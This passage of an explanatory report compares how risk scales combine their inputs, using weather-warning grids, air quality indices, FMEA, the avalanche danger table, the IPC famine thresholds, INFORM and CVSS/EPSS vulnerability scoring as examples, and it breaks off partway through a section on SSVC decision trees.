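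The grid also seemed to treat moderate, severe and extreme as separate outcomes, so a warning could be downgraded as the danger grew. Suppose the forecast for a storm changes overnight, and a category needs at least a 10% chance to justify a warning. The percentages are Taggart and Wilke's:

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | Yellow |
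| Tuesday | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | None |

They solve this by defining the columns as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster chooses a likelihood for every column, and the warning takes the highest level among the chosen cells. This is the worst-criterion rule applied to several cells of one grid. Tuesday's storm would then have a 27% chance of being at least moderate and would also get a yellow warning.

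Their main example is a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours:

| Likelihood | Over 100 mm | Over 150 mm | Over 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (70% or more) | Orange | Red | Red |
| Likely (40% to 70%) | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| Possible (10% to 40%) | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Unlikely (under 10%) | None | None | None |

In their sample forecast, more than 100 mm of rain is likely (66%), and the two higher amounts are possible. The chosen cells are yellow, yellow and orange, so the warning is orange, but only because of the chance of extreme rain. A forecaster who could tick only one cell and chose the most likely column would have issued a yellow warning.

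The grid can also change as the event approaches. In one design, a warning issued two days ahead can't go above yellow, while the same probabilities on the day itself could justify orange or red. This helps a service avoid alarming people too early, but the warning level can then rise even when the forecast hasn't changed.

### Setting thresholds by the cost of mistakes

Taggart and Wilke use an invented river town to show how a service could choose its likelihood thresholds. If the chance of a flood is p, warning is worthwhile when p times the cost of a missed flood is greater than (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The break-even threshold is therefore:

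threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and residents say that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, so the likelihood threshold for a yellow warning is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. At 4 metres the primary school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for orange is 25%. At 6 metres the levee fails and the water cuts off a third of the town. A miss is four times as bad, so the threshold for red is 20%.

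This grid breaks Cox's rules because a red cell sits directly above one with no warning. If the chance of a levee failure rises from 19% to 20%, the town can go from no warning to red. Under Cox's approach that jump is an error, since the expected loss has barely changed, but under Taggart and Wilke's it marks the point at which evacuation becomes worth the disruption. Their approach suits a warning that tells people to act, while Cox's suits a list that ranks risks by size.

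### Scoring forecasts against the grid

The Met Office has relied on subjective judgment to evaluate its impact warnings, and Taggart and Wilke report that a recent attempt at a more objective method ran into difficulties. Taggart and Wilke's method compares each forecast with what happened, at every threshold t in every column. The penalty is t if the forecast was above the threshold and the event didn't happen, and 1 − t if the forecast was below it and the event did happen. Otherwise there is no penalty. Lower totals are better.

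For the levee threshold of 20%, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss, which matches the residents' judgment that a miss is four times as bad. Under these penalties, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of t × (1 − p) for forecasting above the threshold t and (1 − t) × p for forecasting below it, and the first is smaller whenever p is greater than t.

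In the Sydney example, 136 mm of rain fell. With equal weight on every threshold, the scores are:

1. Over 100 mm happened, and the forecast was "likely". It was below the 70% threshold, which costs 0.3.
2. Over 150 mm did not happen, and the forecast was "possible". It was above the 10% threshold, which costs 0.1.
3. Over 200 mm did not happen either, which costs another 0.1.

The total is 0.5. A forecaster who rated all three amounts unlikely would have missed at all three thresholds in the first column and scored 1.8.

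A second version, the warning score, counts only the thresholds that change the colour and gives more weight to the most important ones. For the river town, the weights are 1 for the step to yellow, 3 for orange and 10 for red.

Taggart and Wilke tested both scores on six invented forecasters who issued heat warnings for a million simulated days.

| Forecaster | Matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
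| Knows only the long-run climate, never warns | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Knows the season | 0.188 | 0.098 |
| Also knows the passing weather systems | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Same knowledge, warns too readily | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Same knowledge, warns too reluctantly | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Same knowledge, right colour but often the wrong cell | 0.218 | 0.033 |

Knowing the passing weather systems improved both scores far more than warning at exactly the right thresholds did. But the last forecaster, who matched the best one on colours, got a worse matrix score than the one who knew only the season, because many of the chosen cells were wrong. A wrong tick under the right colour would still mislead anyone who opened the details, so a service that publishes a ticked cell should score the cell as well as the colour.

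Taggart and Wilke also applied the method to real forecasts for one day of Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which brought extreme rain to Queensland in December 2023. The day's final European forecast for Cairns consisted of 51 simulations, six of which exceeded the extreme threshold of 415 mm. This gave Cairns an orange warning, and 370 mm fell, which counted as severe. With their standard weights, the method scored better across 177 rain gauges than the two other systems they tested, on each of the three days they issued warnings. Other weights sometimes changed the ranking, so they advise services to fix the weights before anyone issues a forecast. One day of rain can't show which system is better in general, and they present it only as an illustration.

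The method needs categories that someone can check afterwards. A rain gauge can show whether more than 150 mm fell, but it's much harder to establish whether a storm caused "moderate" disruption. Taggart and Wilke say that a service that warns about impacts could use their framework if it forecast measurable damage in defined areas, but that suitable observations for checking such forecasts are still hard to get.

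## Rules for combining several measures into one level

A grid can combine two measures. To combine three or more, designers usually use a formula, a set of thresholds or a long lookup table. The choice of method can reverse the ranking of the hazards, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

### Three hazards under six rules

Suppose a council scores hazards from 1 to 5 (worst) for harm to people, buildings and roads. Hazard X scores 5, 1 and 1, so it would kill people but damage little else. Hazard Y scores 3 on every measure. Hazard Z scores 4, 4 and 1.

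| Rule | X (5, 1, 1) | Y (3, 3, 3) | Z (4, 4, 1) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 3 | 4 | X, Z, Y |
| Mean | 2.33 | 3 | 3 | Y and Z tie, then X |
| Product | 5 | 27 | 16 | Y, Z, X |
| Geometric mean | 1.71 | 3 | 2.52 | Y, Z, X |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 1 | Y, then X and Z tie |
| At least two measures at 3 or more | No | Yes | Yes | Y and Z tie, then X |

The maximum, or worst-criterion rule, ranks X first, while the other five rules rank it last or joint last. These positions are reversed for Y. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, so it always ranks hazards in the same order as the product, but its results stay between 1 and 5.

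The rules also differ in how they treat changes and in what they assume about the scores.

| Rule | Does it allow compensation? | Can one measure worsen without changing the result? | What the scores must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | No | Yes, unless it becomes the highest | Ranks that are comparable across measures |
| Mean | Yes, point for point | No | Numbers with equal steps and a common unit |
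| Product and geometric mean | Yes, in proportion: halving one score offsets doubling another | No, unless another score is 0 | Quantities with a true zero |
| Minimum | One low score cancels every high one | Yes, unless it was the only lowest | Ranks that are comparable across measures |
| At least two at 3 or more | No, because a 5 counts the same as a 3 | Yes, unless it reaches 3 and completes the pair | Ranks, with a threshold for each measure |

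If Z's harm to roads rose from 1 to 4, the maximum would stay at 4 and the "at least two" rule would still be met, but the mean would rise from 3 to 4 and the product from 16 to 64. The mean and the product lose some of this sensitivity when an agency groups the results into a few levels, because a small worsening can then leave the level unchanged.

A different weakness of the mean and the product is that relabelling the scores can change the ranking, as it did for the average levels of the northern and southern districts. If the five scores become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the means become 6 for X, 4 for Y and 5.67 for Z, which moves X from last to first. The products become 16, 64 and 64, so Y and Z now tie. The rankings by maximum and minimum don't change, and neither does the count if its threshold stays at the third level.

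Taking the maximum or the minimum still assumes that a 4 for roads is as bad as a 4 for people. Counting the measures above a threshold requires only a threshold for each measure, so it is the least demanding of the six rules.

### The worst pollutant or the sum of pollutants

The US Air Quality Index (AQI) uses the worst-criterion rule, as INES does for nuclear accidents. Agencies convert the concentration of each pollutant they measure, including ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, into a value on a common scale. The US Environmental Protection Agency defines the AQI as the highest of these values. An AQI of up to 50 is "good", 51 to 100 is "moderate" and 101 to 150 is "unhealthy for sensitive groups". Three more categories follow, ending with "hazardous" at 301 and above.

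The Air Quality Index (AQI) puts pollutants on a shared scale so that their values can be compared, then reports only the highest. Suppose one town has values of 95 for ozone, 30 for fine particles and 20 for nitrogen dioxide, and another has 95, 94 and 93. Both towns have a moderate AQI of 95, although people in the second breathe much more pollution. The AQI also can't reflect a pollutant that nobody measures.

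EPA partly makes up for this by requiring agencies to name the pollutant with the highest value. If the AQI is above 100, they must also name the groups most sensitive to that pollutant. The public therefore learns the main problem, but not how many others there are.

Critics of such indices also object that a label such as "good" can mislead, because researchers have found no clear concentration below which air pollution stops affecting health.

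Canada's Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) adds up the extra risks of death associated with ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. Its designers estimated these risks by comparing daily pollution with daily deaths in twelve Canadian cities. The index uses average concentrations over the last three hours and converts the total risk to a scale that normally runs from 1 to 10, with scores above 10 meaning very high risk. If ozone alone raised the risk by 2% in one town, and all three pollutants raised it by 2% each in another, the second town's score would be three times as high.

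The addition is valid because the designers added estimated risks, not ranks. But the estimates reflect the mix of pollution in those cities, and they give fine particles the smallest weight of the three pollutants per unit of concentration. Wildfire smoke consists largely of fine particles, so the formula can understate its danger. According to the Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*, officials therefore calculate the index from fine particles alone during smoke events, and update it every hour to keep up with quick changes. Alberta also adjusts the national formula, according to the Government of Alberta's *Air Quality Health Index*.

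### Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or a manufacturing process could fail and decide which to fix first. The car industry has used it since the late 1960s. For each possible failure, a team gives three ratings from 1 to 10:

- Severity: how bad the effect would be.
- Occurrence: how often the cause is likely to arise.
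- Detection: how likely existing checks are to miss the problem, so that 10 means they will almost certainly miss it.

The team multiplies them to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

Multiplying the ratings lets low ratings offset a high one too much. A failure that could kill the driver might get 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a total of 80. A slightly uneven seam that inspectors rarely notice might get 2, 4 and 10, which is also 80. In slides for car makers and suppliers, AIAG and VDA (2019), the American and German industry groups that publish the FMEA handbook, used 80 as an example to show that such different failures can get the same score. Twenty-one combinations of ratings give 80. More worryingly, a deadly failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, lower than a middling one rated 4, 4 and 4, which scores 64.

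The ratings are also just ranks, and their 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000.

Many teams made matters worse by acting only on failures that scored above a fixed number. Suppose the threshold is 100 and a deadly failure scores 120, from 10 for severity, 4 for frequency and 3 for detection. If the team persuades itself that its checks deserve a 2 for detection, the score falls to 80 and the team no longer has to act, although the failure is as deadly and as frequent as before. In its 2009 standard, the engineering body SAE International told engineers not to treat such thresholds as the main reason for acting.

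The handbook that the two industry groups issued in 2019 replaced the number with lookup tables for "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team still gives the same three ratings, then looks up the combination to find a high, medium or low priority. According to the software company PTC, severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International (2021) later added the method to its own standard.

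A table needs only ranks, and its designers can decide that good inspection will never fully offset a deadly failure. The results are coarser, however, because 1,000 combinations share three priorities. People can also misread a "high" priority as a high risk. The priority ranks how urgently the team should consider further measures, so two failures with the same priority may carry very different risks.

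### The avalanche danger table

European forecasters rate the avalanche danger in a region from 1 (low) to 5 (very high). The scale dates from 1993. Its descriptions of the levels cover only some combinations of conditions, so forecasters developed lookup tables to fill the gaps. The current table comes from European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS), whose *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025) describes the table's three inputs. These are snowpack stability (how easily a slope releases an avalanche), frequency (how common places with that stability are) and the size of the largest avalanche that forecasters should expect, from 1 to 5.

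Forecasters begin with the worst class of stability, "very poor", in which avalanches typically start without anyone setting them off. If such places are absent or nearly so, they move on to "poor", in which a skier could typically trigger one, and then to "fair". If the snow is stable everywhere, the level is 1. Otherwise they look up the frequency and size in the part of the table for that stability class. The three parts contain 45 cells between them, including these:

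| Stability | Frequency | Size | Suggested level | Listed alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | Many | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | Some | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | Many | 2 | 3 | None |
| Very poor | Some | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Very poor | Many | 3 | 4 | None |

The table allows compensation. Avalanches that start by themselves in many places get only a 2 if they stay small.

To set the level of each cell in the matrix, Müller, Techel and Mitterer (2025), in *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, asked forecasters across Europe to rate every combination independently and took the median of 76 responses from 12 countries. An earlier table, which Bavarian forecasters drew up in 2003, relied on a handful of experts, and nobody recorded how they reached their decisions.

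The forecasters agreed about the extremes, giving 99% of the votes for the worst cell to level 5 and 97% of those for the mildest to level 1. Across all 45 cells, the median level received 67% of the votes on average, and in 27 cells a second level had enough support for the researchers to list it too. Responses also varied by country, with the average Scottish response putting five cells at level 5 and the average Norwegian and Swiss responses each putting two there.

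An earlier exercise outside Europe produced a similar result. According to the ski magazine PowderGuide, 68 forecasters rated ten scenarios and were not unanimous on any of them.

In the companion paper, *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool*, Techel, Müller and colleagues (2026) examined how 26 warning services used the table over three winters. For dry snow, the typical service departed from the suggested level in only 4% of cases, but the rate was 36% to 39% in Andorra, Scotland and Switzerland. The Swiss figure is especially informative because Swiss forecasters choose the danger level in a group discussion without using the table. Their level, judged separately from the inputs, differed from the table's more than a third of the time.

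The low rates elsewhere could mean that the table matches forecasters' judgment, or that forecasters adjust their inputs to get the level they want. Two results suggest that at least some of it is adjustment:

- Snow in the cell "poor, some, size 2" is officially at level 2. Swiss forecasters gave it a 3 in 57% of 964 cases. Services that follow the table closely rarely did so, and when they issued a 3 they usually recorded a neighbouring cell that was worse on one input.
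- Wet-snow avalanches usually start by themselves, which should mean very poor stability. Bavarian forecasters chose that class in 92% of wet or gliding snow cases and still matched the table 99% of the time, because they recorded smaller avalanches. At level 1, 93% of their cases were size 1, compared with 13% in Tyrol.

Bavaria and Tyrol may have different snow. Techel and colleagues say they can't tell whether this is the right explanation, because nobody can measure avalanche danger independently of the forecasters' opinions.

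Some of the disagreement comes from coarse categories. A few services let forecasters mark where conditions fall within a class, for example "poor, but close to very poor". In the disputed cell, cases that leaned towards very poor stability and many locations were more likely to get a 3. The table can therefore put two days in the same cell even when two forecasters see the same difference between them.

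EAWS revised the table in 2025 after these trials. It removed the alternative level from four cells where forecasters nearly always chose the same level, and removed the colour from six cells they hardly used. The two most disputed cells kept both levels. EAWS has also been rewriting the danger scale, with a vote scheduled for October 2026 and first use planned for the winter of 2027/28.

The table covers one avalanche problem at a time. On a day with 40 centimetres of new snow and strong winds, for example, small loose avalanches might rate a 2, slabs of new snow a 3, and wind-packed slabs a 3 or possibly a 4. Forecasters normally issue the highest of these levels, but when two problems affect the same slopes, Müller and colleagues allow a level higher than the rating for either problem alone.

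### The three famine thresholds

Governments and aid agencies grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases. An area is in famine, the most extreme classification, when it passes three thresholds:

- Food: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- Malnutrition: at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or at least 15% by the circumference of the upper arm.
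- Deaths: at least two people, or four children under five, in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease, as The Independent reported.

Requiring all three thresholds to be met is a form of the minimum rule. If the council's hazards needed a 3 on every measure, only Y would qualify. Starvation in 60% of households can't make up for a death rate slightly below its threshold. This strictness helps people take the word "famine" seriously, but it also makes the classification slow. Children usually lose weight before they die, so by the time an area passes the death-rate threshold, many people are already dead.

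War often prevents analysts from measuring whether an area has reached all three famine thresholds. According to FEWS NET (2025), an American famine early-warning network, the IPC allows them to classify "famine with reasonable evidence" if they have direct evidence for two of the thresholds. They must also judge from other evidence that the area has probably reached the third.

The IPC applied the rule to Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, on 22 August 2025. Data from 1 July to 15 August clearly showed that the area had passed the food and malnutrition thresholds, according to PBS News' *Experts warned that Gaza was at risk of famine*. Deaths were harder to count, partly because Israel severely limited access to the territory, so the analysts inferred that the death rate had probably passed its threshold too. The Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts who check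 such findings, agreed.

An unclassified area could be one of the hungriest places in the Gaza Strip or nearly empty. North Gaza, the neighbouring governorate, got no classification. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported that 40% of households there were in the most extreme phase for food, double the famine threshold, and another 50% were in the phase below. The analysts had entered the area as phase 4, "emergency", but they had too little evidence to classify malnutrition and asked the committee for guidance. The United Nations (2025) said that limited data had prevented a classification, although conditions were probably as severe as in Gaza City, or worse. The analysts also left out Rafah, in the south, because there were signs that most people had gone.

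Israel disputed the classification. In a report dated 11 September, COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates government activities in the territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said the IPC had misused the 15% arm threshold. They also said that the IPC's 30 August reply to its first critics had introduced new problems. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee responded to claims about its analysis in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025).

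The IPC prefers to weigh children and measure their height, but accepts arm measurements where conditions don't allow this (Malay Mail, 2025). Using arm measurements in a war zone was therefore normal practice. It is fairer to question whether 15% by arm measurement means the same degree of malnutrition as 30% by weight and height, because the two methods identify partly different groups of children. The answer mattered here because the death rate was inferred, so the classification needed direct evidence on both other measures, including malnutrition.

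### A geometric mean for country risk

The INFORM Risk index scores countries by their risk of a humanitarian crisis. Its 2024 version combines 74 indicators for 191 countries. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which publishes the method, groups the indicators into dimensions for hazard and exposure, the population's vulnerability, and the resources available to help people cope.

The designers merged hazard and exposure into one dimension because a hazard that reaches nobody poses no risk, however severe it is. Multiplying the two fits this reasoning because zero exposure makes the result zero, whereas an arithmetic mean would give an uninhabited area with the maximum earthquake hazard half the maximum score.

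Within the hazard dimension, INFORM combines natural hazards with human-induced ones, such as conflict, using an equally weighted geometric mean. A country at war is in danger even if it has no earthquakes, so a low score for one type of hazard shouldn't cancel a high score for the other.

A geometric mean can handle this case too, but only if the designer first turns the scores around. Suppose a country scores 9 out of 10 for conflict and 1 for natural hazards:

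1. The ordinary mean is 5.
2. The geometric mean of the risk scores is √(9 × 1) = 3.
3. Subtracting each score from 10 gives safety scores of 1 and 9. Their geometric mean is also 3, which converts back to a risk of 7.

In the second calculation the low risk lowers the result, and in the third the high risk raises it. Reversing the scores also changes the ranking of the council's hazards. Subtracting each score from 6, taking the geometric mean and converting back gives 3.08 for X, 3 for Y and 3.29 for Z, so Z comes first. Users of an index need to know whether high scores meant high or low risk when the mean was taken, which they can't tell from the phrase "geometric mean".

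The Joint Research Centre's *JRC statistical audit of the INFORM Risk index* concluded that the 2024 version adequately represents most of its data, though it found areas for improvement. This evidence is useful but limited, partly because the auditors worked for the same organisation as the developers, who had invited them. They also relied on checks such as how the indicators correlate, which can show whether the index is internally coherent but not whether countries with high scores go on to have more crises.

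Missing data is a harder problem because, according to the method, existing data can never describe every component. Two countries can have the same score even if one has good statistics and the other has old or patchy ones. The index's developers later added a Lack of Reliability Index, which shows data quality separately from the risk score.

### What a designer must decide

The choice of formula depends on how the measures relate to each other. Ozone and smoke can each make someone ill, so taking the worst one or the sum makes sense. A hazard causes harm only if people are exposed to it, so a product or a minimum makes more sense for combining hazard and exposure. Many scales contain both kinds of measure and may need different rules at different stages. Avalanche forecasting, for example, uses a table to rate each avalanche problem and then takes the highest level.

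The designer also has to decide how much of one measure should make up for how much of another. Multiplying three ratings, as in the risk priority number, implicitly sets how far an inspector's ability to catch a fault offsets the danger to a driver's life, and probably few of the engineers who used that number chose this tradeoff on purpose. With a lookup table, the designer has to make each of these choices, which is laborious because three measures with five scores each need 125 cells. The avalanche survey suggests that experts will disagree about many of them.

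A designer can add the measures if each one estimates the same quantity, such as extra deaths. If they are only ranks, it is safer to take the maximum, count the thresholds crossed, or look up the level in a table. Taking the maximum still requires someone to decide that a 4 on one measure is as bad as a 4 on another.

The designer should also decide in advance whether to infer a missing measure, publish no level, or calculate the level without it. The IPC inferred the death rate in Gaza Governorate and published no level for North Gaza. The third choice is the easiest to miss, because the result looks like any other level. For example, an air quality index can come out too low when a monitor is broken. Marking such levels as incomplete would take little effort.

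Most of these questions are easier to settle with examples than by arguing about formulas in the abstract. Designers can write down a dozen invented cases like X, Y and Z, ask the people who will act on the levels to rank them, and then look for a rule that reproduces their ranking. If those people can't agree on whether X is worse than Y, a formula won't resolve the disagreement.

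## Software vulnerability scores that are read as risk

People can misread a score even when the rule for combining its parts is sensible. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades software flaws from 0 to 10 by how bad they could be, but for years many organisations have used it to rank how much danger each flaw poses to them.

Organizations can't fix every software flaw at once, so they need some way to rank them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that submissions of new flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

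### How the base score works

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams around the world, maintains CVSS. To score a flaw under version 3.1, still the most widely accepted, an analyst answers eight questions:

- **Exploitability** (four questions): Can an attacker reach the flaw over a network? Does the attack depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? What access rights does the attacker need first? Does a user have to do something, such as click a link?
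- **Impact** (three questions): How badly would an attack damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system?
- **Scope** (one question): Can the damage extend beyond the component that contains the flaw?

FIRST gives each answer a numerical weight. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formulas. Suppose anyone on the internet can take complete control of a server without a password or a user's help, and the damage doesn't spread beyond that server.

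1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The four weights are for network access, simple conditions, no access rights and no user action.
2. Impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87, where 0.56 is the weight for a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
3. The base score is the sum, 9.76, rounded up to 9.8.

Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 "high", 4.0 to 6.9 "medium" and anything lower "low".

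The formula adds exploitability to impact, so a high value for one can partly offset a low value for the other, but impact counts for more. If the attacker in the example also needed physical access to the server, administrator rights, help from a user and favorable conditions, exploitability would fall to 0.12, but the score would still be 6.0. A flaw scores 0 only if it has no impact.

Exploitability describes how hard an attack would be for someone who knew about the flaw. It gives little idea of whether anyone will try, though it is easily mistaken for likelihood. The base score also leaves out spread, so a flaw in a program on a billion phones can score the same as one in a program that forty companies use.

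FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone, in a section headed "Measures Severity, not Risk". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the score as a reasonable worst case in an environment with no protective measures.

### Fixing everything at 7 or above

Most organisations looked only at the base score and didn't work out how their own use of the software, or what attackers were currently doing, changed the threat, according to experts cited in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*. This is understandable, because the NVD publishes base scores for free, while each organisation has to supply the rest itself. A simple policy is to fix every flaw that scores 7 or more.

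Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tested the policy of fixing flaws that score 7 or more on CVSS by checking which flaws were attacked over the following 30 days. About 239,000 flaws had a CVSS score, and 50.7% of them scored 7 or more. Attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws a month, roughly 5% of those with a score. Of the flaws scoring 7 or more, only about 6% were exploited.

The policy covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, but fixing a random half of all flaws would have covered about half of the exploited ones, so the base score did only about one and a half times as well as chance. Empirical Security builds a competing score, but README describes a similar workload, with more than half of the 25,000 flaws disclosed in 2022 rated high or critical.

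Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit vary by source. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities had 984 entries in August 2023, about 0.5% of all flaws. Empirical Security's much larger figure includes malware activity and detections on individual computers, and presumably many failed attempts.

### A separate probability of exploitation

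FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. The estimates are updated daily and come from a machine-learning model trained on past cases. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS answers, keywords in its description, online mentions, published attack code and attacks that sensors have already detected.

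The first version of EPSS had 16 variables, so that people could calculate the score in a spreadsheet, and the third had about 1,500. The fifth and latest came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. It scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the others, and the previous version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random guess scores about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect model scores 1.

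Security teams judge such scores by efficiency, the share of the flaws they fix that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of the exploited flaws that they fix. Empirical Security compared the fourth version of EPSS with the policy of fixing everything at 7 or above, at roughly the same coverage:

| | CVSS of 7 or above | EPSS, version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
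| Efficiency | 6% | 47% |

These are the developer's own figures, and Empirical Security also sells support for EPSS. Independent tests have been less favourable. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up the monthly EPSS scores that 1,226 flaws had before they entered CISA's catalogue. Before listing, only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score.

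The missing scores are a weakness, but 0.5 is a strict threshold. A flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation can belong near the top of the queue if nearly all the others have a much lower chance. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that a threshold of 0.1 on the third version caught 80% of exploited flaws, and that half of the flaws it flagged were exploited.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared how scoring systems rank flaws. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in CISA's catalogue. They then counted how many of the top 5% under each system entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

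| Published | Flaws | Top 5% | Later in the catalogue | In the CVSS top 5% | In the EPSS top 5% | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The CVSS results depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule. Any flaw with the worst answer to every question except scope scores 9.8, like the server in the example. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored higher than that, and 3,743 were tied at 9.8 for the remaining 1,678 places. The researchers chose the earliest published. The luckiest choice would have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9, still well short of 16. In the 2026 group, different choices could have produced anything from 1 to 5, so the lead of 4 to 3 means little.

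EPSS covered only 40% of the flaws in the 2025 group that were later exploited, far below its developer's figure. This is probably partly because Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. Those flaws are the easiest to predict because attackers keep using exploits that work. Cyentia found that 38% of current exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years ago.

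EPSS also leaves out impact by design, and it estimates the probability of an attack anywhere in the world, which may never reach a given organisation. According to Cyentia, fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organisations.

Hellsten and colleagues compared several scores on a reconstruction of the network involved in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Some of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin, which has its own scoring system. The team points out that power substation equipment tends to have very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. A hostile government might attack it for other reasons, but like the unlikely disaster in hazard B, such an attack would rank near the bottom on likelihood alone.

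A score can also change when the flaw hasn't. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, presumably because version 5 of the scoring model replaced version 4 that day. A team that acts on every flaw above a fixed threshold could have had a different list of flaws to handle that day.

### Two flaws in opposite order

Flaws E and F are invented. Flaw E is the server flaw from the worked example, in a program that attackers have shown little interest in. If an attacker gets a user to click a link, flaw F lets the attacker read every file on the system, but not change or delete anything. Its base score is only 6.5, but code for attacking it is already circulating.

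| | Flaw E | Flaw F |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| EPSS probability (30 days) | 2% | 70% |
| Probability over a year | 22% | Nearly 100% |
| Policy: fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or above | Fix | Leave |
| Policy: fix everything with an EPSS score of 10% or above | Leave | Fix |

The yearly figures use a formula from Hellsten and colleagues, 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), where p is the 30-day probability. The formula assumes that p stays constant, which they call naive.

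Suppose an attack on either flaw is equally likely to reach this organisation. Flaw F is 35 times as likely as E to be exploited this month, so the team should fix F first unless E would cause more than 35 times the loss. If F is on a server that stores canteen menus and E is on one that runs hospital equipment, for example, E should probably come first. Over a year, F is only about 4.6 times as likely to be exploited, so leaving E unfixed for good is much harder to justify than leaving it until next month.

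Multiplying the two scores gives 0.2 for E and 4.55 for F, but these products aren't expected losses, because the base score doesn't measure the size of a loss. Total control of a server could easily cost a hundred times as much as a leaked file, yet its base score is only about one and a half times as high. Hellsten and colleagues still suggest combining several scores. Koscinski and colleagues warn that this can amplify confusing signals, and recommend interpreting each score with knowledge of the organisation's own systems.

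These numbers can change quickly. A week after its publication in December 2025, CVE-2025-68613 had a base score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and it was on both of Martinuz and Ceravolo's lists. By day 30 its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, but its base score had fallen to 8.8, which was too low for the CVSS list. The base score fell because the NVD's own assessment was now available and the researchers preferred it to another provider's. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 11 March 2026.

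CVSS scorers often disagree. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 professional users whose ratings of the same flaw differed from one another's and from their own earlier ratings.

### The labels in CVSS 4.0

CVSS 4.0, released on 1 November 2023 according to the NVD, keeps the number but adds a label showing what information went into it. "CVSS-B" means the score uses only the base metrics. A "T" means the scorer added threat information, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, and an "E" means they added information about the organisation's own systems. A score with all three is labelled "CVSS-BTE".

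According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the calculation assumes the highest severity for any extra information that nobody supplies, so threat information can lower a score but never raise it. A CVSS-B score of 9.3 may describe a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or one that nobody has checked for exploitation.

The labels show which metrics a score includes, but only to people who know what the letters mean. They also don't make anyone collect the missing information. Earlier versions already had optional metrics for threats and local conditions, and most organisations ignored them. The letters are also easy to drop when someone copies the number into a spreadsheet or a headline. A full CVSS-BTE score is a better guide to what to fix first than the base score alone, but it is not a probability or an expected loss.

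### A decision tree with no score

CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and published the first version of an alternative in 2019. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Are attackers exploiting the flaw, is there a public method for exploiting it, or neither?
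2. Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software?
3. Can attackers automate the early stages of an attack?
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's essential work and the public's wellbeing?

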